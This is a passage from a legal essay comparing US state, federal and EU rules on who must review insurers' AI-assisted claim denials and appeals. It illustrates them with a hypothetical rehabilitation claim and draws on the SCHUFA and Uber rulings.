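In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must "individually review the denial", which is not the same as reviewing the patient's file. Colorado requires the AI system to base its determination on the patient's clinical history, but requires the clinician only to review and approve the denial and to check the policy's terms. The law does not define "review". Read literally, it requires the program to take account of an infection in the patient's history but lets the clinician approve a refusal that doesn't mention it.

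Four of the six laws also address the data. California, Washington and Colorado forbid AI from basing its determination solely on group data, while Illinois requires physicians to set the criteria that an automated process applies. The ban on group data seems aimed at forecasts like the 14-day one. But the program used the woman's own details to choose comparison patients, so an insurer could argue that the program used her data too. Colorado's wording strengthens that argument because it bans group data only when the system makes no "reference to the individual's data".

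### "Not the sole basis" and "made only by"

Washington's law sets two limits that are easy to confuse. AI "shall not be the sole means" of refusing, delaying or changing care, and only a licensed physician or health professional may refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. The sponsors' press release, Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), leads with the ban on AI as the sole means, which on its own would achieve much less than the rule about who decides.

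A sole-basis rule restricts the grounds for a refusal but does not specify who must make it. A rule requiring a clinician to make the decision does not specify how much weight the clinician may give to the software. The table shows how each rule would probably apply to the rehabilitation claim if it were the only rule in the statute.

| What the insurer does | AI must not be the sole basis | A clinician must make the decision |
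|---|---|---|
| The payment system stops payment on day 14 and nobody looks | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| A clerk checks the forecast against the policy and refuses | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| A doctor approves the refusal without opening the file | Doubtful | Arguably lawful |
| A doctor reads the forecast, then the file, and agrees | Lawful | Lawful |

The third row is the most troublesome. A regulator would argue that a doctor who reads nothing adds no basis for the refusal beyond the forecast, and has not really made a decision either. The insurer would reply that the doctor had the power to disagree and chose not to. California weakens that reply by combining its rule about who decides with a duty to consider the patient's history.

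Arizona instead requires the medical director to use "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which includes the nurse's as well as the program's. The word "solely" weakens this rule, because a director who also looks briefly at the file has not relied solely on a recommendation. Utah's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a judgement separate from the AI's recommendation and not dictated by it, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, a law firm's survey (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

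Colorado combines the two formulas. An insurer may not issue a medical refusal "solely on the output" of an AI system without a professional's review and approval, so the software can write the refusal as long as a qualified person approves it. In Iowa the difference between the formulas matters in practice for six months, because until January 2027 its new law forbids only refusals, delays and downgrades that rest on AI alone.

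None of the six laws prevents the doctor from seeing the forecast before reading the file. An insurer can keep the nurse's screen as it was in the invented claim, with the forecast beside the progress notes.

### Stricter drafts that failed

Florida legislators twice tried to impose a stricter duty on insurance claims in general. The Florida Senate's *SB 794* (2025), as filed, required a "qualified human professional" to review, approve and sign off on every refused claim. The insurer had to record that person's name and title, the date and time of the review, and the grounds for refusal, including anything an automated tool had contributed. The letter to the claimant had to identify the reviewer.

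The bill also said that AI "may not serve as the basis" for deciding whether to refuse a claim. That could have ruled out a refusal even when a person had checked a program's recommendation before adopting it. A committee changed this to a ban on AI as the sole basis (Florida Senate, *CS/SB 794*, 2025), and the bill died in another committee in June 2025.

The next year's bill, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), allowed software to recommend refusals but required the person deciding to analyse the facts and the policy independently of any AI system, check the accuracy of the system's output, and determine that the policy did not cover the claim. This is clearer than Arizona's "independent medical judgment", because it names the work that the person must do without the software. But the bill set no order for these tasks, so a reviewer who had already seen the system's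 output could still have said that their analysis was independent.

The 2026 bill also changed who could learn the reviewer's identity. The insurer would keep the name in its records, and the letter to the claimant would give a unique identifier and contact details. An identifier protects employees from angry claimants while letting a regulator trace a careless reviewer. It is less useful to a claimant who wants to know whether the same person later handles the appeal, unless the insurer also uses the identifier in the appeal.

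The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's history page for *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). A companion bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 202* (2025), died in committee the same day.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 246* (2026) went further. It would have required a licensed physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign every adverse determination and take responsibility for the clinical judgement. If AI had contributed materially to a refusal, the law would have presumed the refusal invalid unless the insurer showed that someone had reached the same result through documented clinical judgement, without relying on the AI.

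That presumption would have shifted the burden of proof to the insurer. In the rehabilitation claim, the insurer would have had to produce notes showing why the doctor thought the woman could manage without daily care, and a signature alone would not have been enough. The rule might also have discouraged insurers from showing doctors useful software, since any influence the software had on the result would have put the refusal at risk. The sponsor's bill never reached a final vote. The Senate withdrew it from its files on 28 May 2026, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *SB246* (2026) record, which gives no reason.

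Arizona's law was also stricter at first. An earlier version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) banned using AI to refuse a claim on any ground involving medical judgement. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, refusing a claim without an individual review would also have counted as unprofessional conduct, which could have put the doctor's licence at risk. The enacted version contains neither provision.

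### Refusals outside these laws

An insurer can refuse payment without judging whether the patient needs the treatment. Her policy may have lapsed, it may exclude the treatment, or the home may have sent its notes too late. Laws that cover only medical necessity generally let software make these refusals alone. The Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 134/45* sends disputes over administrative decisions through a separate procedure. An early Arizona draft expressly exempted incomplete paperwork, according to the Arizona House of Representatives.

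The exemption is reasonable because checking whether someone paid a premium takes no medical training. But insurers could easily exploit it. If the therapist's notes for day 11 are missing, an insurer could refuse further days for lack of documentation instead of deciding that the woman has recovered. The phrase "in whole or in part" in the California and Colorado laws covers refusals with mixed reasons, but not a refusal that cites only the missing notes. Iowa's reviewer rule may close the gap for prior authorization from January 2027, because its text covers any denial or downgrade of a request and does not mention medical necessity.

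Insurers can also downcode a claim, which means paying it at a lower rate than the provider billed. Indiana forbids insurers to downcode on the basis of AI alone, without a health professional reviewing the patient's record. Illinois has passed a law requiring human review of all downcoding, but RISE Health reports that it doesn't take effect until 2028.

Claims for a damaged car or a flooded house fall outside all six laws. *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of the Florida bill, reports that insurers use AI on such claims to analyse accident photographs, estimate settlements and detect fraud. The bill would have covered most insurers in the state, including those that pay injured workers. The person signing a refusal would have needed legal authority to settle claims rather than a medical licence, which makes sense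 for disputes about property damage.

For these kinds of insurance, many states rely mainly on a model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. RISE Health reports that a majority of states have adopted it in some form. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions insurers make with AI, and it calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their use of AI. It does not require a person to decide each refusal.

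The largest gap in state rules on refusals concerns health cover through an employer. A company can buy insurance for its workers or pay their medical bills from its own funds. Companies that pay the bills themselves often hire an insurer to handle the claims. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) preserves state insurance law but forbids states to treat a self-funded employer plan as an insurer, so state rules on refusals generally do not bind these plans. A worker's card may carry a familiar insurer's name without showing which rules apply.

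Illinois exempts self-insured plans but tries to reach some of them indirectly by applying its rules to companies that review treatment on their behalf. An employer could argue that this still interferes with a plan that federal law governs.

Federal rules also govern Medicare Advantage, including its appeals. If the woman with the broken hip has a Medicare Advantage plan, a state law requiring a clinician's decision doesn't help her, although RISE Health notes that the federal rules also provide for clinicians to review refusals. Washington's legislators left out privately managed plans for people on low incomes too, but said they meant to include them "as soon as feasible".

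### The cost of review and the federal challenge

Supporters of these laws cite both professional ethics and statistics on refused claims. Washington's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued that only physicians should refuse care because they have sworn to do no harm. California's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, said in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025) that insurers nationwide refused more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them.

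As in Medicare Advantage, the rarity of appeals strengthens the case for a check before the refusal, but Becker's figures do not show that software caused the refusals. The consumer group Public Citizen claims in its *Tracker* of state legislation that AI has increased refusals, "often wrongfully". If that is right, a law that lets a doctor quickly approve a program's proposals would do little to reverse the increase.

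Insurers and business groups object to the cost and to the differences between states. Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, opposed the 2026 Florida bill, according to its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). The cost is hard to establish. Florida's legislative staff called it "indeterminate", and Arizona's budget staff could not estimate their law's effect in advance, according to the Arizona Legislature.

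As a rough estimate, suppose that a proper review takes a doctor 15 minutes longer than a quick approval, at $160 an hour. That adds $40 to each refusal. If the insurer refuses 7.4% of requests, as Medicare Advantage insurers did in 2022, the added cost averages about $3 per request. The true figure would be higher, because doctors would also spend time on files that they end up approving. Specialists of the kind Iowa requires may also cost more. Still, confining the duty to refusals keeps it fairly cheap, and some of the money would go toward correcting mistaken refusals.

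The complaint about inconsistency is stronger for paperwork than for the decision itself. Alabama requires an annual certification, Maryland requires quarterly reports of refusals, and Washington requires insurers to report how many refusals involved AI. RISE Health calls the result a "growing patchwork". But an insurer could use one review procedure everywhere, in which a specialist reads the whole file and signs the reasons, and vary only the letters and reports. The procedure would have to meet the strictest state's standard, which insurers may not want to pay for in every state.

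A single federal rule or a federal ban on state rules could remove the differences. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to take it out. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the states kept legislating. Silverboard and colleagues reported that, as of late May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare.

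State insurance laws have some protection from federal override that other state AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not displace a state law regulating insurance unless the federal statute specifically concerns insurance. Congress could still write an override that names insurance, but much would depend on what counts as a law about AI. In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must review every medical refusal, whether a program, a nurse or a colleague proposed it, so a ban on state AI laws might leave that duty in place.

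## Who must decide the appeal against an insurer

When a patient appeals a refusal, someone new must review it. Federal rules determine who that is for most Americans with health cover from a private employer, whether the employer buys insurance or pays the medical bills itself. Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, each have their own federal rules. None of these appeal rules mentions AI.

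### The employer-plan rule

ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, entitles a worker whose plan has refused a claim to "a full and fair review by the appropriate named fiduciary", according to a regulatory notice on govinfo. A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in the interests of others, here the plan's members. The named fiduciary is the person or body the plan identifies as legally responsible for running it, including deciding appeals. Regulators set out a procedure for this review in 1977 and revised it in 2000. The current version is *Claims procedure* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

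Suppose the woman with the broken hip is 58 and has health cover through her job. She has 180 days to appeal. She can send in her therapist's notes and a letter from her surgeon, and the reviewer must consider them even if the first doctor never saw them. If she asks, the plan must also give her free copies of every record relevant to her claim, including anything it generated while deciding, whether or not anyone relied on it. The 14-day forecast appears to qualify, so the insurer could not withhold it by claiming that the doctor had ignored it.

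The appeal goes to a named fiduciary, who must not be the individual who refused the claim or that individual's subordinate. The ban on subordinates makes sense, since few employees want to overrule their boss. But the Department of Labor's *Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation FAQs* confirm that the first decider's direct supervisor can hear the appeal, even though the supervisor may have trained the first decider and set the whole team's targets.

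The fiduciary may not defer to the first decision. The Department of Labor interprets this as requiring the fiduciary to consider the full record and decide independently whether to grant the claim. The fiduciary therefore has to decide whether the woman still needs daily care, not merely whether the first doctor had a reasonable basis for thinking she did not.

If the refusal rested even partly on medical judgement, the fiduciary must consult a health professional with training and experience in the relevant field. That professional must not be someone who advised on the first refusal or who works under anyone who did. Several states require a clinician to make the first refusal, but the employer-plan rule lets a fiduciary who is not a clinician, such as a benefits manager, decide the appeal. The Department of Labor expects the fiduciary to weigh the professional's advice and then decide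 independently.

The plan must also identify, on request, the medical experts who advised it on the refusal, including any whose advice it ignored. It must name each expert, because the Department of Labor does not accept the name of the expert's employer or a list of qualifications instead. If the plan offers a second internal appeal, the same requirements apply, with another new reviewer.

These requirements cover health and disability claims. For other benefits, such as pensions, the rule requires a full and fair review by a named fiduciary but doesn't expressly bar the person who refused the claim from deciding the appeal.

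Two further protections apply to disability claims and, under Affordable Care Act regulations, to most health plans. A plan may not hire, pay or promote its reviewers and experts based on how likely they are to support refusals. Before upholding a refusal, it must also show the claimant any new evidence or reasoning early enough for the claimant to respond. If the appeal reviewer reran the forecasting program and got 15 days, that figure would presumably count as new evidence, and the patient could respond to it before the plan decided.

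### When the approved days run out

A length-of-stay forecast can also affect whether a patient has a refusal to appeal. Under the employer-plan rule, a plan that cuts short a course of treatment it has already approved has made an adverse determination. It must warn the patient early enough for her to appeal and get a decision before payment stops.

The rules differ if the plan approved only 14 days. The Department of Labor does not require formal notice that an approved course of treatment is about to end as planned, so an insurer that approves 14 days because the software forecast 14 can let the approval run out. The patient must then request more days and can appeal only if the plan refuses. If her request is urgent and she makes it at least 24 hours before the approved days end, the plan must answer within 24 hours.

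In Medicare Advantage, the end of a pre-approved block of days counts as a termination of care, even though the insurer never promised more days. The patient must receive notice and can appeal straight away. This makes it harder for an insurer to use a forecast to set the date care ends without anyone having to defend that date.

### Medicare Advantage and Medicaid

Under the Medicare Advantage appeal rules, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Only a physician who had no part in the first decision may decide the appeal. Neither reviewer has to share the treating doctor's specialty. The regulations website CustomsMobile reprints these rules under the heading *Requirements Applicable to Certain Integrated Dual Eligible Special Needs Plans*, although most of them apply to ordinary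 Medicare Advantage plans.

The Medicare Advantage rule is stricter than the employer-plan rule about the reviewer's qualifications but looser about independence. For ordinary Medicare Advantage plans, it does not bar a subordinate of the person who made the first decision from hearing the appeal. Every Medicare Advantage insurer must also employ a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of both refusals and appeals, so the two reviewers may well report to the same person.

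When an insurer rejects an appeal and it passes automatically to the outside reviewer, the insurer must send the reviewer the case file and a written explanation. HHS's *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan* gives the insurer 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal and 30 days for a standard request for treatment.

A patient about to lose payment for nursing-facility care can skip the insurer's own appeal and go straight to an outside reviewer. She must receive notice at least two days before coverage ends, and she then has until noon the next day to call or write to the reviewer. The reviewer must ask for her views and decide by the end of the day after it has the information it needs. If the insurer delays the decision by sending records late, it pays for the extra days. Otherwise, a patient who stays in the facility and loses the appeal pays for the days after coverage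 ended.

Most states hire private companies to run at least part of their Medicaid programmes. The federal rule for these companies, copied in CustomsMobile's *Handling of grievances and appeals*, requires the people deciding appeals to be "individuals" who took no part in the earlier decision and are not subordinates of anyone who did. For appeals about medical necessity, they must have clinical expertise in treating the patient's condition. The company must also give the patient the case file, including any new evidence it has generated.

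If the company upholds its refusal, the patient can request a state fair hearing, according to eCFR's *Resolution and notification*.

| | Employer health plan | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a medical appeal | Named fiduciary, after consulting a health professional | Physician | Individuals with clinical expertise in the condition |
| Can the first decider hear the appeal? | No | No | No |
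| Can the first decider's subordinate hear it? | No | Not expressly barred in ordinary plans | No |
| Can the patient argue in person? | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes |
| What follows if the refusal stands | External review, if the patient asks | Outside review, automatically | State hearing, if the patient asks |

Workers in employer plans may have to make their whole case on paper, which gives them less of the participation that Fuller thought essential.

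### Who the named fiduciary is

ERISA allows a company to be a named fiduciary. Under federal guidance from 1975, a plan can also name a committee and identify its members by position, such as the head of human resources. A plan can therefore have a named fiduciary without giving the patient any person's name to look up. The employer-plan rule has special deadlines for boards of trustees that decide appeals at their quarterly meetings. Many employers instead give the power to decide appeals to the insurer that handles their claims.

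ERISA entitles workers to a copy of the plan documents, so the woman with the broken hip can find out which person or body is the named fiduciary. The documents may name only a committee or an insurance company. If her appeal fails, the denial letter must give the specific reasons and the plan provisions behind them, but it doesn't have to name the person who decided or include their signature. She may find that name in the records she can request, if anyone recorded it.

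A claimant can insist on knowing which doctor advised on the refusal, but the employee who rejected her appeal may remain anonymous. A plan can satisfy the naming requirement by naming an insurer with thousands of employees, without identifying anyone who read her file. She knows from the company's name whom to sue, and a company can usually afford to pay, but the name is much less useful for checking that the second reviewer was not the first reviewer's subordinate.

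### External review

In external review, neither the insurer nor the employer decides the appeal. Regulations under the Affordable Care Act set the minimum standards for these reviews in private health cover. A review organisation assigns clinicians to the case. The review covers disputes over medical judgement, but generally not disputes over whether a policy had lapsed.

The insurer or plan sometimes keeps some control over who reviews an appeal. Where a state runs the process, the state or an independent body assigns the review organisation, and neither the insurer nor the patient may choose it. Self-funded employer plans that use the federal process hire the review organisations themselves, but they must normally contract with at least three and rotate cases among them. Rotation stops a plan from sending every difficult case to the organisation most likely to agree with it, but the organisations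 still depend on the plan for work.

An external reviewer's decision binds the plan and the patient, except where the law gives either of them another remedy, such as a lawsuit. In Medicare Advantage, CMS hires the external reviewer. A patient who loses at that stage can ask for a hearing if enough money is at stake, but the insurer can't. Medicaid patients always have the right to a state hearing. States may also offer them an external medical review, which the eCFR says must be free, optional and independent of both the state and the insurer.

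If the outside reviewer restores payment, the insurer must carry out a decision it did not make. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the insurer can defend itself by citing a second decision against the patient, made by someone who does not take orders from the insurer.

However, external review does not relieve the plan of its own duty to provide the full and fair review that ERISA requires. Under the eCFR text, a state's external review procedure is not part of that review, and workers can sue without using it. A named fiduciary who never opened the file could not easily argue that an outside doctor's later reading made up for that failure.

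In Britain, an identifiable person makes the comparable decision. A policyholder complains first to the insurer, which normally has eight weeks to respond, and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free to consumers. An investigator there proposes an outcome, and either side can ask for an ombudsman's decision instead. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which created the scheme, required the ombudsman to decide what was fair and reasonable in the ombudsman's own opinion, and to give written reasons and sign them. The decision binds the insurer only if the policyholder accepts it, and a policyholder who rejects it can still go to court.

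Unlike American external review of health claims, the British scheme also covers car and home insurance. A policyholder can tell from an ombudsman's signature who made the final decision, but not how much of the reasoning was drafted by software.

### Whether software may draft or decide the appeal

The American appeal rules do not forbid a reviewer to use software to summarise the file or draft the letter. *Morgan* allowed officials similar help. The person who signs an AI-written draft must still do what the rules require, which in an employer plan means considering the full record and reaching an independent decision.

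The case against letting software decide appeals is strongest in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid. Medicare Advantage requires a physician to decide an appeal about medical necessity, and a program is not a physician. Nor does a program seem to be one of the "individuals" that the Medicaid rule requires. These rules apply even when the patient wins the appeal. Most insurers' systems allow software to approve a first request alone. Patients would be unlikely to complain if software also reversed a denial on appeal, but the Medicare Advantage rule would prevent an insurer from automatically correcting even an obvious mistake about medical necessity this way.

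The employer-plan rule is more open to argument because a company can be the fiduciary. ERISA's definition of a person includes companies but not computer programs, so a plan could not name software as the fiduciary. An insurer could still let a program issue decisions in the company's name and argue that a company may act through its systems as well as its staff.

The wording of the rule counts against that argument. It bars the "individual" who made the first decision from deciding the appeal, and the Department of Labor describes the reviewer as "whoever that individual is". The consulted health professional must also be an individual, so at least one person must take part in every medical appeal, though only as an adviser. The insurer's argument would be strongest in an appeal over whether a worker's cover had lapsed, because the rule requires no health professional there.

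As of May 2026, according to KFF, regulators had not explained in guidance or an updated regulation what a "full and fair" review means when a plan uses AI. Labour officials have brought one relevant case, alleging that a large company that administers employer plans used an automated process to refuse claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each case. The company settled, and a fund now compensates workers for improper refusals. The case suggests that officials object to refusals that nobody has assessed individually, but a settlement does not establish what other plans may automate on appeal.

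CMS has gone further for Medicare Advantage, though its 2024 memo deals with coverage decisions in general. Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence* quotes CMS as saying that the insurer is responsible for making sure its software follows the coverage rules. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, highlights the memo's rejection of algorithms that rely on a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, doctor's recommendations or clinical notes. An insurer that used such an algorithm to uphold a refusal would presumably break the same rules, since the patient's entitlement to care does not change on appeal.

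MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, wants CMS to clarify who must make the initial refusal. Its *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends guidance that a suitably expert individual must review and authorise every medical refusal, including those that automated systems propose. The same requirement would apply when a company approves less than the doctor requested. The guidance would also specify that automation tools alone may not make adverse determinations, according to MACPAC's slides of the same title (2026).

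The Medicaid rule already requires "an individual" to make these refusals, but the commission evidently thought the word might not stop a company from treating a program's proposal as the decision. Its recommendation concerns first refusals, while the rule on appeals relies on the similar word "individuals".

Oklahoma requires the companies that run its Medicaid plans to use medical staff for appeals over refusals. The state Medicaid agency's rule, OHCA's *External medical review and clinical expertise*, bars them from using "any automated claim review software or other automated functionality" for those appeals. Read broadly, this would rule out an AI-written summary of the file as well as an automated decision. The state offers no external medical review, so a strict rule for the internal appeal matters more there than elsewhere.

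### When both reviewers see the same forecast

The independence rules keep the first doctor, and sometimes that doctor's subordinates, out of the appeal, but an insurer can still show both reviewers the same screen. If both doctors see the 14-day forecast beside the progress notes and give it the same weight, the patient has not had an independent second assessment.

The rules work even less well if the insurer automated the first refusal. The employer-plan rule bars the individual who refused the claim from deciding the appeal, but if a program refused it, there may be no such individual. Any employee could then decide the appeal without breaking the ban, including one who runs the program.

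A simple calculation shows what the patient stands to lose. Let c be the chance that a reviewer who properly checks a wrongful refusal will correct it, and let a be the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the forecast without checking. The share of wrongful refusals that the appeal corrects is then

(1 − a) × c.

Suppose reviewers correct 80 of every 100 wrongful refusals when they always check the forecast. If they accept it unchecked in half the cases, they correct 40. That number would be the same whether the reviewer was the first doctor's colleague or a stranger, because the error comes from the forecast.

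An insurer could have appeal reviewers read the clinical notes and write down a provisional view before they see the forecast. The federal appeal rules allow this but don't require it. It would be better than hiding the forecast altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the Department of Labor's view that the reviewer must consider the full record. Hiding it also might not help the patient, who may want the reviewer to see that the forecast predates her infection.

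A second program would help only if it added something new. Freiesleben and colleagues treat a conflicting forecast from an equally good model as a reason to reverse a refusal. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if both were trained on the same patients' records, because they may make the same mistakes.

The patient has limited ways to test the forecast herself. If a plan uses a rule or guideline to refuse a claim, the Department of Labor requires it to disclose that rule on request, even if an outside company developed it and considers it secret. The plan does not have to disclose the data behind the rule. The patient could learn that her insurer stops paying at the forecast date, but not whether the patients in the comparison group had infected wounds.

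An outside reviewer owes the insurer no loyalty as an employer but may still see the software's forecast, because the Medicare Advantage insurer prepares the file and the rules do not require it to leave the forecast out. In fast-track appeals, though, the insurer bears the burden of proof. It would have to show from the patient's condition on day 14 that she no longer needed to stay, and a forecast from day one is poor evidence of that.

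## Which decisions count as solely automated under data-protection law

American rules on refusals and appeals protect a patient when an insurer turns her down, whatever tools it used. Under European data-protection law, a patient's rights also depend on how the insurer reached its decision.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their health or reliability. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must respect this right.

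The Court of Justice of the European Union treats Article 22(1) as a ban, although the article describes a right. It held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that an organisation can break the rule even if the person affected never invokes it. Exceptions apply, for instance when an automated decision is necessary for a contract, but they require safeguards such as the right to contest the decision. An organisation whose decision falls outside Article 22(1) needs no exception and does not have to provide those safeguards.

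### The three conditions and an insurer's refusal

Suppose the woman with the broken hip lives in Germany, and her private insurer stops paying for the rehabilitation home on day 14. Article 22(1) covers the refusal if it is a decision, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects.

The regulation does not define "decision". Its preamble says the word may include a "measure", and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The insurer's letter easily qualifies, and so would stopping the payments without one.

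The effects are also serious enough. In *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives court rulings and pension decisions as examples of decisions with legal effects, and a bank's refusal of credit as one with similarly significant effects. An insurer's refusal probably has legal effects, because it settles what the insurer will pay under the contract. At the very least, it significantly affects a patient who can't afford the care herself. Using the forecast only to choose which file a nurse opens first probably has neither kind of effect.

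The wording of Article 22(1) also covers favourable decisions, so a European insurer could not avoid the article by automating only its approvals. Although a patient has no reason to complain about a full approval, an automatic approval for 14 days when she asked for 21 is also a partial refusal.

The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. If the payment system stops paying on day 14 and nobody looks at the case, the decision is clearly solely automated. It remains so if a doctor reviews the case only on appeal, because Article 22 lists human intervention among the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

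Lawyers disagree about whether a decision is solely automated if a person approves it before it takes effect. Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in 2020 that one could argue that Article 22 does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an algorithm's recommendation. In 2023, the Court of Justice examined a loan refusal and considered whether the recommendation was itself the automated decision.

### The SCHUFA case

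SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks and other businesses a score for how likely a person is to meet future payments. It assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. The 14-day forecast in the rehabilitation claim works the same way.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it had used or their weights. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

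In October 2018, OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in Wiesbaden's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself a solely automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union answered yes, taking the three conditions in turn:

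- **A decision.** The concept is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the Court already described the score as produced automatically.
- **Significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected OQ significantly, although SCHUFA itself had refused her nothing.

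The Court applied the second condition to the score, not to the lender's refusal. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision, a detail that the judgment doesn't mention. On the Court's reasoning, such an employee could not make SCHUFA's score any less automated and could affect the outcome only under the third condition, by giving the score less weight.

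The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its score largely determined the result. OQ would also have had nobody to explain the score to her. The GDPR entitles people subject to solely automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but SCHUFA could have withheld this on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

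Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The court did not say how often a refusal must follow a low score before a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the commercial lawyers Boardman and Lölfing say that the judgment applies only where the score weighs heavily in the final decision. They criticise commentators, including Hamburg's data-protection authority, for extending it to AI-based decision systems in general. They also doubt the factual premise, because in their experience credit agencies' contracts tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But such a clause is weak evidence of what lenders do, and the Wiesbaden court's finding was about their practice. Noguera expects the ruling to affect other fields that rely heavily on automated assessments, including health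 and insurance.

### When a doctor signs what a vendor's score suggests

Suppose a separate company calculates the 14-day forecast and sends it to the German insurer, whose doctor signs the refusal. If the insurer almost always stops paying once the forecast date has passed, the forecast looks very much like SCHUFA's score. The company may then have made a solely automated decision by producing the forecast, whatever the doctor does later.

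However, a high rate of agreement does not by itself show how much the forecast influenced the doctor. Suppose the doctor ends payment for 95 of every 100 patients who reach their forecast date. If doctors who had never seen the forecast would have ended it for 60 of them, the forecast accounts for about 35 refusals. If they would have ended it for 94, the forecast made almost no difference, and the doctor was mostly agreeing with an accurate prediction. The Court of Justice relied on how often refusals followed low scores and did not require this comparison. A patient would therefore cite the 95% agreement rate, and the insurer would want to show the judge that doctors would have ended payment for nearly all the same patients without the forecast.

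Who answers for the forecast also depends on whether the vendor is a controller. In SCHUFA, one controller passed a score to another. A vendor that only runs software on the insurer's instructions is not usually a controller, so the insurer would have to answer for both the forecast and the refusal.

If the insurer built the software, a single company holds both the model and the patient's file, and can explain how it calculated the forecast. Boardman and Lölfing suggest that courts may distinguish SCHUFA from cases without that information gap. An insurer could therefore weaken a claim based on SCHUFA by doing its own forecasting, but it would still have to show that its doctor took a real part in the refusal.

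### How much a person has to do

The most influential test comes from guidelines that Europe's national data-protection regulators adopted jointly in 2017 and revised in February 2018. As Metikoš (2023) summarises it in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a decision is solely automated if no person intervenes meaningfully. To count as meaningful, the intervention must be more than symbolic, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

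In the rehabilitation claim, the nurse who recommends ending payment would fail this test if she could only pass the file on. The insurer's doctor has the authority to add days, and presumably the competence, but would still fail by signing without reviewing the file.

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers, and an internal risk team then decided whether to close their accounts. The first Amsterdam court to consider these closures ruled for Uber, according to WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021*. The judge concluded that the decision involved human intervention because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

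On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts as solely automated because Uber had not shown enough human involvement, as Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers, explains in an article for Fountain Court (2023). Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it did not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases where the team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Uber had not made its reviewers' qualifications clear either.

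A second employee's signature didn't help Uber, because the court wanted evidence of what the two employees had done. An insurer in the same position would need more than a doctor's name on each letter, such as notes of what the doctor read, records of calls to the rehabilitation home, and figures for how often doctors had allowed more days than the forecast. Uber's failure to speak to the person affected counted against it, though the judges did not say that a reviewer must always do so.

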